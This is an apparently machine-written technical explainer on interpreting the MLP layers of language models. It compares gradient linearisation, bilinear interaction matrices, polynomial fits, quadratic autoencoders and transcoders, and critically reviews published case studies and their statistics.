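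Another feature fires on "is" in theological and political texts. The direct path favours forms of "to be", and a single head supplies the context. The head's top tokens include "mythology", "soul", "existential" and "Divine", and on real examples it picked up "spirit" and "Plato". The researchers suggest that this may be a common way to compute "this token in that context". This explanation is the most readable of the five, but we can't tell from a sum of two contributions whether both are necessary. As in the toy case, that depends on the constant and on what the neurons do when one of the two is missing.

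The feature for `'t`, as in "doesn't", is the clearest example of how linearisation can mislead. De-embedding worked well, ranking `'t` first and also finding misspellings such as "didnt". Attention seemed almost irrelevant, contributing only 0.34 in total on one example, excluding a constant and the contribution from the start-of-text marker. The team then tried resample ablation, replacing the attention output with the output from a prompt where the feature was inactive. The activation changed by 1.1226, more than three times the amount attributed to attention. They concluded that linearisation had been misleading, possibly because it misses nonlinear effects in the MLP.

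The two numbers aren't quite comparable, though, because 0.34 measures part of the attention output against zero, whereas the ablation measures the whole output against that of another prompt. They could differ even if the MLP were perfectly linear. A fairer linear prediction would be v multiplied by the difference between the two attention outputs. If that also came out near 0.34, the MLP's nonlinearity would explain the discrepancy. Either way, the first number wouldn't have justified concluding that attention doesn't matter.

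### The two-layer case and the count of 512

The fifth feature belongs to the second MLP of the two-layer model. It fires on the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before "John" in `{'name': 'John'}`. The main contribution from attention comes from a head in the first layer that detects the colon just before the quotation mark. The head's attention falls off steeply for tokens further back.

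The direct path was much harder to interpret. The top ten tokens were all uninterpretable, and the expected quotation mark ranked 159th. Averaging the gradient over the 100 most strongly activating examples moved the quotation mark up to 87th. The averaged and single-example gradients shared 119 of their top 200 tokens, so the choice of example mattered a good deal.

Some of the strange tokens did increase the activation. When the researchers changed only the direct path so that the second MLP received "corro" instead of the quotation mark, the activation rose by 0.1079. They also moved gradually from the original token's embedding to that of "VERY". The activation rose at first, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and fell. The gradient was accurate near the original embedding, but this is little help in predicting the effect of swapping tokens, because another token's embedding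 can be far away and the model never receives anything in between.

The team also expressed the target in terms of upstream features in the first MLP's output. Of these 16,384 features, 512 had scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, though the team had hoped that only a few would stand out. They took this as a sign that the two dictionaries are densely connected.

The count is weak evidence for that, because a threshold based on the spread of the scores will catch a few per cent of them for most bell-shaped distributions, whether the scores are large or tiny. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 373 would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 745 would lie that far away in either direction. The count of 512 is somewhat more than expected if the team counted only high scores, and fewer than expected if they counted both ends.

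A target that depends on only one upstream feature could still produce a count this large. Suppose v is exactly that feature's decoder vector, and the other decoder vectors point in random directions. In 512 dimensions, their dot products with v have a standard deviation of about 1/√512, or 0.044. The one relevant feature then scores 1 and all the others have small scores, but about 350 scores are still more than two standard deviations above the mean. The small scores come from overlap between directions, which is unavoidable in superposition, and a dictionary with 32 times as many features as dimensions always produces many of them.

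Dense coefficients also don't imply dense attributions, because only a few upstream features are active on any one token and the inactive ones contribute nothing, whatever their coefficients. A more informative measure would be how many active features we need to account for, say, 90% of v·x on typical inputs.

The connections may still be dense. The highest-scoring upstream feature and the target fire on very similar text, but each often fires strongly where the other fires weakly, so the target isn't just a copy of the upstream feature. Of the other high-scoring features, one responds to the start of a quoted value in a different notation, and another fired on a token that the researchers' code displayed as gibberish.

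### When the approximation holds

The researchers directly tested how well a gradient from one input applies to others. For the `'t` feature, they used prompts of the form "The quick brown fox …" with different last words, added v to the MLP's input and measured the raw score. They also compared the gradient at each last word with the gradient at "doesn't".

| Last word | Raw score | Raw score after adding v | Increase | Cosine similarity of gradients, frozen | Cosine similarity of gradients, not frozen |
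|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| testing | −1.45 | 1.44 | 2.89 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| test | −0.95 | 2.46 | 3.41 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| eat | −0.64 | 3.72 | 4.36 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| will | 1.11 | 6.16 | 5.05 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| dont | 2.52 | 8.63 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The increase more than doubles from the first row to the last, whereas it would be the same in every row if the MLP were linear. The direction v raises the score in every row, but the size of the effect depends on how close the input is to one that already activates the target.

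The two-layer feature shows the same pattern. Across 48 examples, the gradients for the 24 that activated it most strongly had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with one another, but only 0.11 with the gradients for the other 24. The team also added each upstream feature's decoder vector to the second MLP's input, one at a time. v predicted the resulting changes very well in a prompt that strongly activated the target, but its predictions were useless in one that didn't activate it. They suspect that strongly activating inputs lie close together in a region where the MLP behaves consistently.

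A linear formula may therefore describe what makes the target stronger or weaker when it is already on, but not why it is off on most text. And to know whether the formula applies to a new input, we already have to know roughly how active the target is there, which is what we want to explain. That is a serious weakness under the definition of a closed-form explanation given earlier.

It may seem that features spread over many neurons should be safer to linearise, since each neuron changes only a little. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, a collection of short experiments and notes, examines this argument for a layer of 100 GeLU neurons. If an input of size t is spread evenly over n neurons, each receives t/√n, and the output in the same direction is

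√n σ(t/√n)

With n = 100 and t = 1, this gives 0.54, and a linear approximation around zero gives 0.50. With t = 10, the output is 8.4 and the linear approximation gives 5. So spreading a feature over n neurons only delays the nonlinearity until the input is √n times as large. If half the weights are positive and half negative, the curved parts cancel exactly and the output is t/2 for every t, provided nothing else is driving the neurons.

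Whether a gradient can be trusted therefore depends much more on how far a change moves each neuron, relative to the range over which its activation function bends, than on the number of neurons. A weakly active upstream feature usually makes a small change. Replacing a token's embedding or removing the whole attention output makes a large one, particularly in a small model, and the team's attributions went wrong in those cases.

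Linear formulas fitted by regression have a different weakness. If all four inputs in the toy case are equally common, the best linear fit is 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. Its slopes are a quarter of the gradient at (1, 1) because the fit averages over inputs where the neuron is inactive. Its error is 0.25 on all four inputs, whereas the gradient formula is exact at (1, 1) but has a large error at (0, 0). A good regression fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the gradient is reliable at a particular input.

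The regressions on Pythia-70M do suggest caution about linear approximations for outlier features, which typically have very high activations on the first few tokens of a text and on its first full stop or line break. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* lists the five features in each of layers 1 to 4 for which a linear map did worst compared with a small neural network, and half of these twenty are outlier features. The comparison used squared error, which gives extra weight to features with high activations, so the outlier features may not be the most nonlinear in relative terms. But an unusually large activation would also push neurons well beyond the range of a linear approximation.

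The main reason to accept these limitations is speed. Once we have computed one gradient, a single matrix multiplication gives scores for all 48,262 tokens, whereas testing by intervention would require a separate run for each token. The researchers thought direct intervention was often sufficient and more reliable. Linearisation is most useful for producing a shortlist. If gradients from many strongly activating examples agree, we can average them and check the largest coefficients by changing the inputs.

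### Errors across several MLPs

If a path runs through two MLPs, we can linearise both and multiply the gradients, but the errors compound. Suppose the toy neuron's output, n, feeds into a later neuron that computes ReLU(3n − 1). At (1, 1), n is 1, the later neuron outputs 2, and its gradient with respect to a and b is (6, 6). Extending this approximation to (0, 0) gives −10 instead of 0. The later layer triples the first layer's error of 3 to 9, and adds an error of 1 because the later neuron is off at (0, 0), where its linear approximation gives −1. At (1, 0), the first neuron is off, so the combined gradient is zero whatever the later layer does.

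In the two-layer case study, the doubly linearised path was easier to read than the direct path. Its top tokens included several that introduce a quoted value, and the expected quotation mark ranked 102nd, compared with 159th on the direct path. This may be because more of the relevant computation runs through the first MLP. But readable tokens don't prove that the coefficients are accurate, and the team did little to check them. For a related path that started from an attention head and passed through both MLPs, they tested the unexpected fourth-ranked token, "perhaps". It activated the target at 0.787, compared with 4.535 for the normal context, so the method found a real but weak effect even after two approximations.

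### What later work kept

Three of the four researchers soon moved from differentiating the MLP to replacing it with a transcoder, in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, published on 30 April 2024. In the paper that followed, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) count their own linearisation work among the methods that describe connections only for a given input. An attribution is the upstream feature's activation multiplied by a gradient, and in an ordinary MLP both factors change with the input. They add that averaging over many inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the average doesn't show how important a connection is on any particular input.

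Dunefsky and colleagues keep most of the other steps. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector that applies directly to the MLP's input, so it can replace v. They de-embed this vector in the same way. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for mostly Polish surnames. They also still trace contributions back through attention heads while holding the attention weights constant.

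Other methods use the gradient itself. Some circuit graphs, which trace a prediction through many features on one input, use it to set the strengths of their connections. Jacobian SAEs use it during training to encourage sparse connections across the MLP.

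## Exact quadratic formulas and polynomial approximations

A gradient taken at one input gives coefficients that are reliable only near that input. A bilinear layer, which is one kind of MLP, has coefficients that hold for every input. Each of its neurons multiplies two linear functions of the residual stream, where an ordinary neuron applies a function σ to one. The product is nonlinear, so the layer can still compute something like an AND gate, but it is simple enough that the sum over neurons reduces to a single quadratic formula.

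### The interaction matrix

Let pₖ and qₖ be the two vectors of input weights for neuron k, and cₖ the weight from that neuron to the target feature. The target's raw score is then

Σₖ cₖ (pₖ·x)(qₖ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ cₖ pₖqₖᵀ

Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product of the i-th and j-th coordinates of x in the score. Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, we can replace the two corresponding entries with their average, which makes Q symmetric without changing any output. Q has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

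To get a formula in features, we write x as a sum of upstream decoder vectors dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation fᵢ:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢᵀQdⱼ) fᵢfⱼ + terms that involve the error term

The bracket is a fixed connection strength for a pair of upstream features, much as a virtual weight is for a single feature. Normalisation is only a minor problem here because it divides every term by the same number, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

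The formula is exact but not short. Pearce's team used dictionaries with four times as many features as the 512 dimensions of their smallest language model, and 2,048 upstream features form about 2.1 million pairs. That is no fewer coefficients than in the earlier formula for an ordinary MLP, though no neurons remain in this one. Their SAEs keep only the 30 most active features at each token, so at most 465 pairs contribute to the score on any one token. (This also means that the formula gives the target's pre-activation. Whether the target ends up among the 30 depends on the other features.)

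A second way to shorten the formula uses eigenvectors. Any symmetric matrix splits into directions vᵢ of length 1, all at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

This version has one term per dimension and no products between different terms. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best k-term approximation to Q. If no dropped eigenvalue exceeds m in magnitude, the error is at most m|x|² on any input x. Pearce and co-authors hope that such bounds could one day support safety guarantees. This one is probably loose, because it allows for the whole residual stream pointing in the dropped direction that causes the most error.

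### The toy case as a product

Suppose one bilinear neuron reads negation, a, with its first set of weights and negative sentiment, b, with its second. It computes ab, so the product that only approximated the ReLU neuron is now exact for all values of a and b. The interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are +½ and −½, and the eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, which gives

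ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

| a | b | (a + b)²/4 | (a − b)²/4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If only one input is on, it activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel however strong the input is. When both inputs are on, the second term vanishes and the first remains. So if we suspect an AND gate, we should look for a pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign.

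The eigenvectors are harder to interpret than the formula they came from. Nobody would name "negation plus negative sentiment" or "negation minus negative sentiment" as a concept, and we have to recombine them to recover a and b. Interpretation is harder still if the target combines two AND gates, ab + cd, because the eigenvalue +½ then occurs twice. The directions a + b and c + d are valid eigenvectors for it, but so are a + b + c + d and a + b − c − d, which mix the two gates. Pearce and colleagues warn that an eigenvector need not have a single meaning, and they expect the requirement that eigenvectors be orthogonal to be a particular problem when many eigenvalues are large.

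### The negation circuit

The circuit that the toy case imitates is in layer 4 of a 33-million-parameter model trained on the TinyStories dataset. Pearce's team call its target feature *not-good*. A counterpart, *not-bad*, is also active on negation words but makes negative rather than positive words more likely to follow. The two features' decoder vectors are nearly opposite (cosine similarity −0.975).

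The interaction matrix contains AND-like connections between negation and negative sentiment, as well as one connection with the opposite sign, from the only positive-sentiment feature among the top contributors. A product of negation and a sentiment variable s explains both signs. If s is positive for negative sentiment and negative for positive sentiment, the product pushes towards *not-good* in the first case and *not-bad* in the second. The connections in this circuit are much stronger than those between typical pairs of upstream features, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

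Two eigenvalues stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. If we let a and b be the projections of x onto the two directions halfway between the corresponding eigenvectors, their joint contribution is

1.28ab − 0.02(a² + b²)

which is almost a pure product. To check what the directions mean, the researchers projected several known vectors onto the two eigenvectors. The difference between the output vectors for "bad" and "good" lined up with the sentiment features, and the MLP's input on a text that begins with "not" lined up with the negation features.

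The readable two-term formula accounts for only about half of the variance in the *not-good* feature's activation, even though the researchers picked this circuit because it was clear. Its correlation with the activation is 0.66 (44% of the variance), rising to 0.76 (58%) at large activations. Both figures apparently cover only inputs on which the feature is active. Since the full formula is exact for the layer, the remaining variance must come mainly from the 510 eigenvectors that the two-term formula leaves out.

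### How many features have short formulas

Pearce and colleagues then applied the same approximation to many output features without selecting them by hand. They tested a layer about two thirds of the way through each of three models: the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector per feature and was above 0.75 for most features with two. Low correlations generally occurred only for features with low activations.

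This is better evidence than one chosen circuit, and it suggests that a few directions often dominate. But the researchers computed the correlations only on inputs where the target was active, because inactive features are mostly noise, so the test can't detect false alarms. In the toy case, (a + b)²/4 tracks ab closely when both inputs are on with similar strength, and it would score very well. But it also gives ¼ when a is 1 and b is 0, and 1 when a is 2 and b is 0, although ab is 0 in both cases. The eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue corrects these errors and makes the formula an AND gate, but omitting it may barely lower the score on active inputs.

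The result also depends on the dictionary. The team trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

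The first SAE was nearly as good as the last by the usual measure of quality, but few of its features had short formulas. In the less-trained SAEs, the correlations fell into two groups, one low and one high, and the low group shrank with training. Longer training may move the features towards directions that the MLP computes. However, the target direction in this method still comes from an SAE trained on data, and a poor direction will have a long formula even if the layer does something simple.

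A stronger test of the eigenvectors uses a network whose rule is known. Pearce's team chose a handwritten-digit classifier from an interpretability challenge, which had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. They trained a bilinear version and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. This gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target picture. Because the formula squares an image's projection onto the eigenvector, the negative also counts as a match. The decomposition therefore recovered the mechanism and did not just fit the outputs well, although a quadratic formula is unusually well suited to a rule that ignores the sign of a match.

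### Approximating an ordinary MLP

Without a bilinear layer, there is no exact quadratic formula, but there may be a close quadratic approximation. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the least-squares polynomial fit to an ordinary MLP directly from its weights. The derivation assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance, or a mixture of several Gaussians. Among all distributions with that mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the least additional structure, so the polynomial shouldn't pick up quirks of a particular dataset.

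For a single Gaussian, the coefficients of the best linear fit are

Σₖ cₖ E[σ′(uₖ·x)] uₖ

where uₖ again contains the input weights of an ordinary neuron, with any bias absorbed, and E is the average over the assumed inputs. This is the gradient from the previous section, with the slope at one input replaced by the average slope. For ReLU, the average slope is simply the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. The same reasoning gives the quadratic fit an interaction matrix,

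½ Σₖ cₖ E[σ″(uₖ·x)] uₖuₖᵀ

where σ″ measures how sharply the activation function bends. We can decompose this matrix into eigenvectors exactly as before.

Such fits can be very good, even for a single ReLU with a standard normal input. Its average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and it is active half the time, so the best linear fit is 0.399 + 0.5x. This fit has a variance of 0.25, which is 73% of the output's variance of 0.341. The best quadratic fit, 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x², explains 97% of the variance.

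| x | ReLU(x) | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
| −3 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 | 3.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.90 | 7.69 |

The quadratic is accurate where most inputs lie but very inaccurate far outside that range, where it rises on both sides. The 97% figure also depends on the neuron being on half the time. If the mean input is one standard deviation below zero, the neuron is on for 16% of inputs, and the linear fit explains 37% of the variance and the quadratic 80%. At two standard deviations below, the neuron is on for 2.3% of inputs, and they explain 9% and 35%.

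The toy neuron ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) shows what this means for features. Suppose a and b are independent and each is on half the time. If we pretend that they are Gaussian with the same means and variances, then on inputs of 0 and 1 the quadratic fit simplifies to

0.88ab + 0.04(a + b) − 0.06

It gives −0.06 when both features are off, −0.02 when one is on and 0.90 when both are on. The correct values are 0, 0 and 1, so it explains the neuron well and recovers the AND. If each feature is on only 10% of the time, the same procedure gives about 0.03 when both are on, so it misses the AND almost entirely.

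The error there comes from the Gaussian assumption, not the quadratic, since the product ab fits all four inputs perfectly. Under a Gaussian with the right variance, both features being on would be an extreme event that almost never happens, but it happens on 1% of inputs. SAE features are designed to be far sparser than these. The input to a neuron that sums many weak features may be closer to Gaussian, so the method could still work for part of a layer, but the rare strong combinations are usually what matter for a target feature.

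Belrose and Rigg tested their method on images, where the assumption is more reasonable. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a mixture of Gaussians imitates well. The exact solution for a mixture requires a covariance matrix with 95 billion entries, because 784 pixels give 307,720 distinct products of two pixels. So they computed the quadratic's coefficients for standard normal inputs and then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. The adjusted quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, measured on samples from the mixture.

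They also tested whether the approximation captured what the original network relies on. They used the coefficients of the linear fit to find the ten most important directions in pixel space, then removed these from real test images. Removing four brought the network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, though people could still read the digits. The approximations' accuracy fell along with the network's. This is causal evidence about the original MLP, but it mostly supports the linear part of the formula.

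Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. They suggest fine-tuning their polynomial on real data when a Gaussian is too restrictive. This would avoid the problem with sparse features but turn the derivation into a regression. A cubic might fit rarely active neurons better, but they consider degree 2 the highest feasible degree for layers of realistic width.

### Which models the exact formula covers

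According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), most deployed language models still use gated layers rather than ordinary MLPs or bilinear layers. Like a bilinear layer, a gated layer multiplies two linear functions of the input, but it first passes one of them through a nonlinear function, so it has no exact interaction matrix. The most common version, SwiGLU, uses z·sigmoid(βz) as the nonlinear function. Belrose and Rigg's derivation extends to gated layers, with the same assumption about the inputs.

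Developers could use bilinear layers instead, which appears to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on TinyStories. With the same amount of data, the final loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, and SwiGLU needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model's loss. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs compared models with about 500 million parameters and also found almost no difference between the two kinds of MLP. Also replacing the softmax in attention with a product raised the data requirement by about 4%. Riggs puts the plausible range for this fully polynomial model between 15% worse and 10% better. Smaller versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings favoured standard attention. All the models in these comparisons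 were far smaller than current commercial ones.

It may also be possible to convert an existing SwiGLU model to a bilinear one. If β is 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and SwiGLU becomes bilinear. Pearce's team fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, lowering β gradually to 0 over the first 120 million tokens and then training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. An explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original, because fine-tuning may have changed how a given feature arises. Where conversion isn't an option, one can train a transcoder to imitate the original model's MLP.

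### More than one layer

Exact formulas get long quickly when we follow a feature through several bilinear layers. If one layer computes ab and cd, the next can multiply them to get abcd. The degree can double with each layer, so L layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. With 30 active upstream features, one layer allows 465 products of degree 2. Two layers allow 40,920 products of degree 4, and three allow about 38.6 million of degree 8, not counting products of lower degree.

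A trained network may use only a small part of this freedom. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked three bilinear layers to classify photographs of house numbers. They developed an algorithm that ranks the directions between layers by their importance to the whole network, and they could remove about 70% of these directions without losing any accuracy. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm of the interaction matrices) was on products of an input with a constant. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these two layers were mostly linear. Only the last layer did much multiplication of inputs with each other, so the network's degree-8 polynomial was close to a quadratic in practice.

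That is encouraging, but recognizing house numbers is an easy task and the network was small. It was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than a ReLU network of the same depth, although the paper claims equal accuracy. The researchers expect deeper models to contain interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

One can still compute some properties of a long polynomial without writing it out. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define a cosine similarity between all the coefficients of two polynomial networks and calculate it layer by layer. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, and the similarity detected the change from the weights, without any images containing the diamond. The same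 measure could compare a shortened formula with the full one. But scores below 1 depend on how much the errors matter on Gaussian inputs, so a formula could score highly and still fail on the rare combinations that activate a sparse feature.

### Quadratic dictionaries

One can make the dictionary quadratic instead of the language model. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) replaces the usual encoder with quadratic functions of the form xᵀWx, where x is a vector of the model's activations. A dictionary entry can then describe a curve or a cluster in several dimensions, not only one direction. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct all pairwise products of the coordinates of x. It works on any model because it needs only activations as input.

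In a follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. They compared entries that use a single squared direction, sparse combinations of such squares, and unrestricted quadratics. Entries with more freedom gave lower reconstruction error. Most of the sparse combinations needed no more than about five dimensions. One of them is positive on "for" in phrases like "for example" and negative on "for" elsewhere, whereas an ordinary SAE would need two features to capture both cases.

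These formulas are exact, but they give the entry's activation in terms of the residual stream at the same layer and don't show how earlier layers produced that stream. To get a formula in upstream features, we would have to substitute the preceding MLP into xᵀWx. The result is a polynomial, of degree 4, only if that MLP is bilinear too. The researchers haven't yet tested what happens to the model when they remove an entry.

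Their comparison of different training runs suggests that any explanation that starts from a dictionary may depend on which run produced the dictionary. Between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training rewarded sparsity, individual entries agreed by 15 to 50%, while the spaces spanned by all entries together agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. If ordinary SAEs behave the same way, two researchers could derive correct formulas for the same layer and still be explaining different sets of features.

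## Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

Exact quadratic formulas need a bilinear layer, which most deployed models don't have. A transcoder works with a model as it is. It is a separate network with one wide hidden layer, and researchers train it to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input while using only a few hidden units at a time. They then analyse the transcoder in place of the MLP.

The version that Dunefsky and colleagues use takes the MLP's input x and computes

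z = ReLU(E x + b)

T(x) = D z + b′

and training minimises

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

These are the equations of a sparse autoencoder, except that the first term of the loss compares the output with MLP(x) instead of x. Each hidden unit is a feature, with its encoder vector in E and its decoder vector in D. For GPT-2 small, the transcoders have 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons in the MLP. Because the encoder vectors apply to the MLP's input, they show how each feature is computed, at least in the transcoder.

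### A fixed weight between two features

Suppose the target feature is in a later layer and has encoder vector e. One of the terms in the residual stream is the output of the earlier MLP whose transcoder we have. If y is that MLP's input, the layer's contribution to the target's pre-activation is

e·MLP(y) ≈ e·T(y) = Σⱼ zⱼ (dⱼ·e) + b′·e

where zⱼ is the activation of transcoder feature j and dⱼ is its decoder vector. The attribution to feature j is therefore zⱼ(dⱼ·e). The activation zⱼ depends on the text, but the dot product dⱼ·e is a virtual weight and therefore input-independent.

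Dunefsky and his co-authors illustrate the advantage with a feature for Polish surnames. An intervention on one text may show that this feature helps to activate a later one. But it doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without activating the later one. With the virtual weights of all upstream features, we can at least list the ones that might activate the later feature.

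Since zⱼ is itself a ReLU of a dot product, we can repeat the step and ask which still earlier features activate feature j. If fᵢ are their activations, dᵢ their decoder vectors and eⱼ the encoder vector of feature j, the full formula for the target is roughly

ReLU( Σⱼ (dⱼ·e) ReLU( Σᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ) fᵢ + rⱼ ) + r )

where rⱼ and r collect the biases and all other inputs. This has the same shape as the exact formula for an ordinary MLP, with transcoder features in place of neurons, and it has more terms. The nonlinearity is still there. The formula is easier to use because few of its terms are nonzero on any one token. One transcoder for Pythia-410M had 32,768 features, of which 44 were active on an average token. With luck, each of those 44 also has a meaning.

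### The toy case

Let a transcoder feature have a virtual weight of 2 from negation, a, another of 2 from negative sentiment, b, and a bias of −3. Its activation is

ReLU(2a + 2b − 3)

for all values of a and b. Linearisation gave the coefficients (2, 2) at the input (1, 1) but (0, 0) at (1, 0), where the neuron is off. The transcoder's weights are 2 and 2 at both inputs, and the bias explains why one upstream feature alone isn't enough. So this one line covers all four rows of the toy table, as well as inputs such as (2, 0), where the feature is on although b is off.

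We have to report the bias, which Dunefsky et al. leave out of their attributions, because the two weights alone can't distinguish an AND from an OR. Gradients have the same limitation.

The formula also depends on normalisation, which the team again freeze at a scale s measured on each input, so it becomes ReLU(s(2a + 2b) − 3). If other features increase the residual stream's norm and s falls from 1 to 0.7, the ReLU's input with both upstream features on is 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, and the downstream feature stays off. The value of s affects whether the upstream features reach the threshold, but not their ranking.

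### Reading features from their connections

A formula in transcoder features is only useful if people can understand those features. To test whether they can, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random features from a Pythia-410M transcoder with 50 from an SAE trained on the same MLP's input. They judged each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clearer difference was that 16 of the interpretable SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the interpretable transcoder features.

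They then tried to work out what layer 8 features in GPT-2 small respond to, without reading any of the texts. In these blind case studies, they could look at activations, attributions and de-embeddings, but could refer to a prompt's tokens only by position.

For feature 355, the researchers started from a prompt on which it had an activation of 11.91. At the current position, two layer-0 features whose de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon made large contributions. One position earlier, a feature for years such as 1973 and 1971 contributed through an attention head. A layer-6 feature also contributed, and its strongest virtual weights connected it to layer-0 features for Eastern European and English surnames. So did an opening bracket a few positions further back. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in citations, then looked at the texts and found examples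 like "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

The paper gives the number of blind studies as both eight and nine. Its summary table lists nine, of which five succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. In one of the five successes, the researchers correctly predicted that the feature would be largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed "biology" for a feature that responds to scientific subjects in general, which was too narrow. In the other, they guessed a specific phrase about estimated totals, but the feature depended on many earlier tokens through attention.

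This is a good record for a method that doesn't involve reading the text, and because the researchers didn't know the feature's label, they couldn't notice only the connections that fit it. But they were predicting labels rather than activations, so their successes show that large weights and attributions often lead to the right upstream features, without showing that the coefficients are accurate.

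### The "greater-than" circuit

Testing a specific behaviour allows a quantitative comparison. After "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small assigns more probability to two-digit numbers above 37 than to other two-digit numbers. Earlier research traced this behaviour to a few components, including the MLP in layer 10, and analysed that MLP neuron by neuron.

Dunefsky's team ran all 100 prompts of this form and looked for the layer-10 transcoder features whose activations varied most across them. The strongest virtual weights into these features through one attention head in layer 9 came from layer-0 features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three features that varied most each responded to years in a certain range and raised the probability of later years.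 This suggests a simple mechanism in which a few features with overlapping ranges together produce the "greater than" behavior.

To compare features with neurons, the researchers kept only the k features or neurons that varied most and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability of all other years. When k was below 24, transcoder features scored higher than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the score because it raised the probability of all years about equally. The researchers also show the curve without this feature, though they only knew to remove it after seeing the result. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original model's score.

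The comparison may slightly favor the transcoder. A transcoder feature is usually zero, but a GeLU neuron's average output can be well away from zero, so setting the neuron to zero may disturb the model even if the neuron has nothing to do with years. Replacing the neurons with their average outputs would be a better baseline.

### Where weights are enough

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this kind of analysis to find out how many features we can describe from weights. Their method WeightLens has three steps:

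1. It de-embeds a feature's encoder vector and keeps the tokens that score at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the model.
2. It finds earlier transcoder features whose virtual weights to the feature are outliers by more than 3 standard deviations, and adds their tokens to the list.
3. It runs the model on each listed token alone and keeps those that activate the feature.

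The last step is necessary, even though it doesn't come from the weights. If the virtual weights were normally distributed, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer of the Gemma transcoders would pass the second step by chance.

One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B shows why de-embedding isn't enough. The feature responds to "all", but its highest-scoring tokens are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. It also has a very large virtual weight from a layer-18 feature whose own top tokens are forms of "all", so WeightLens gets the right answer through that upstream feature.

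This worked for at least one token in 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These are mostly features that respond to a particular word in any context. In Gemma and Llama they are common in early layers, rare in the middle and somewhat more common again towards the end. On a sample of about 250 features per layer in Gemma, a language model rated the descriptions at least as clear as those based on activating texts. But the features were more likely to fire on things that the descriptions didn't mention.

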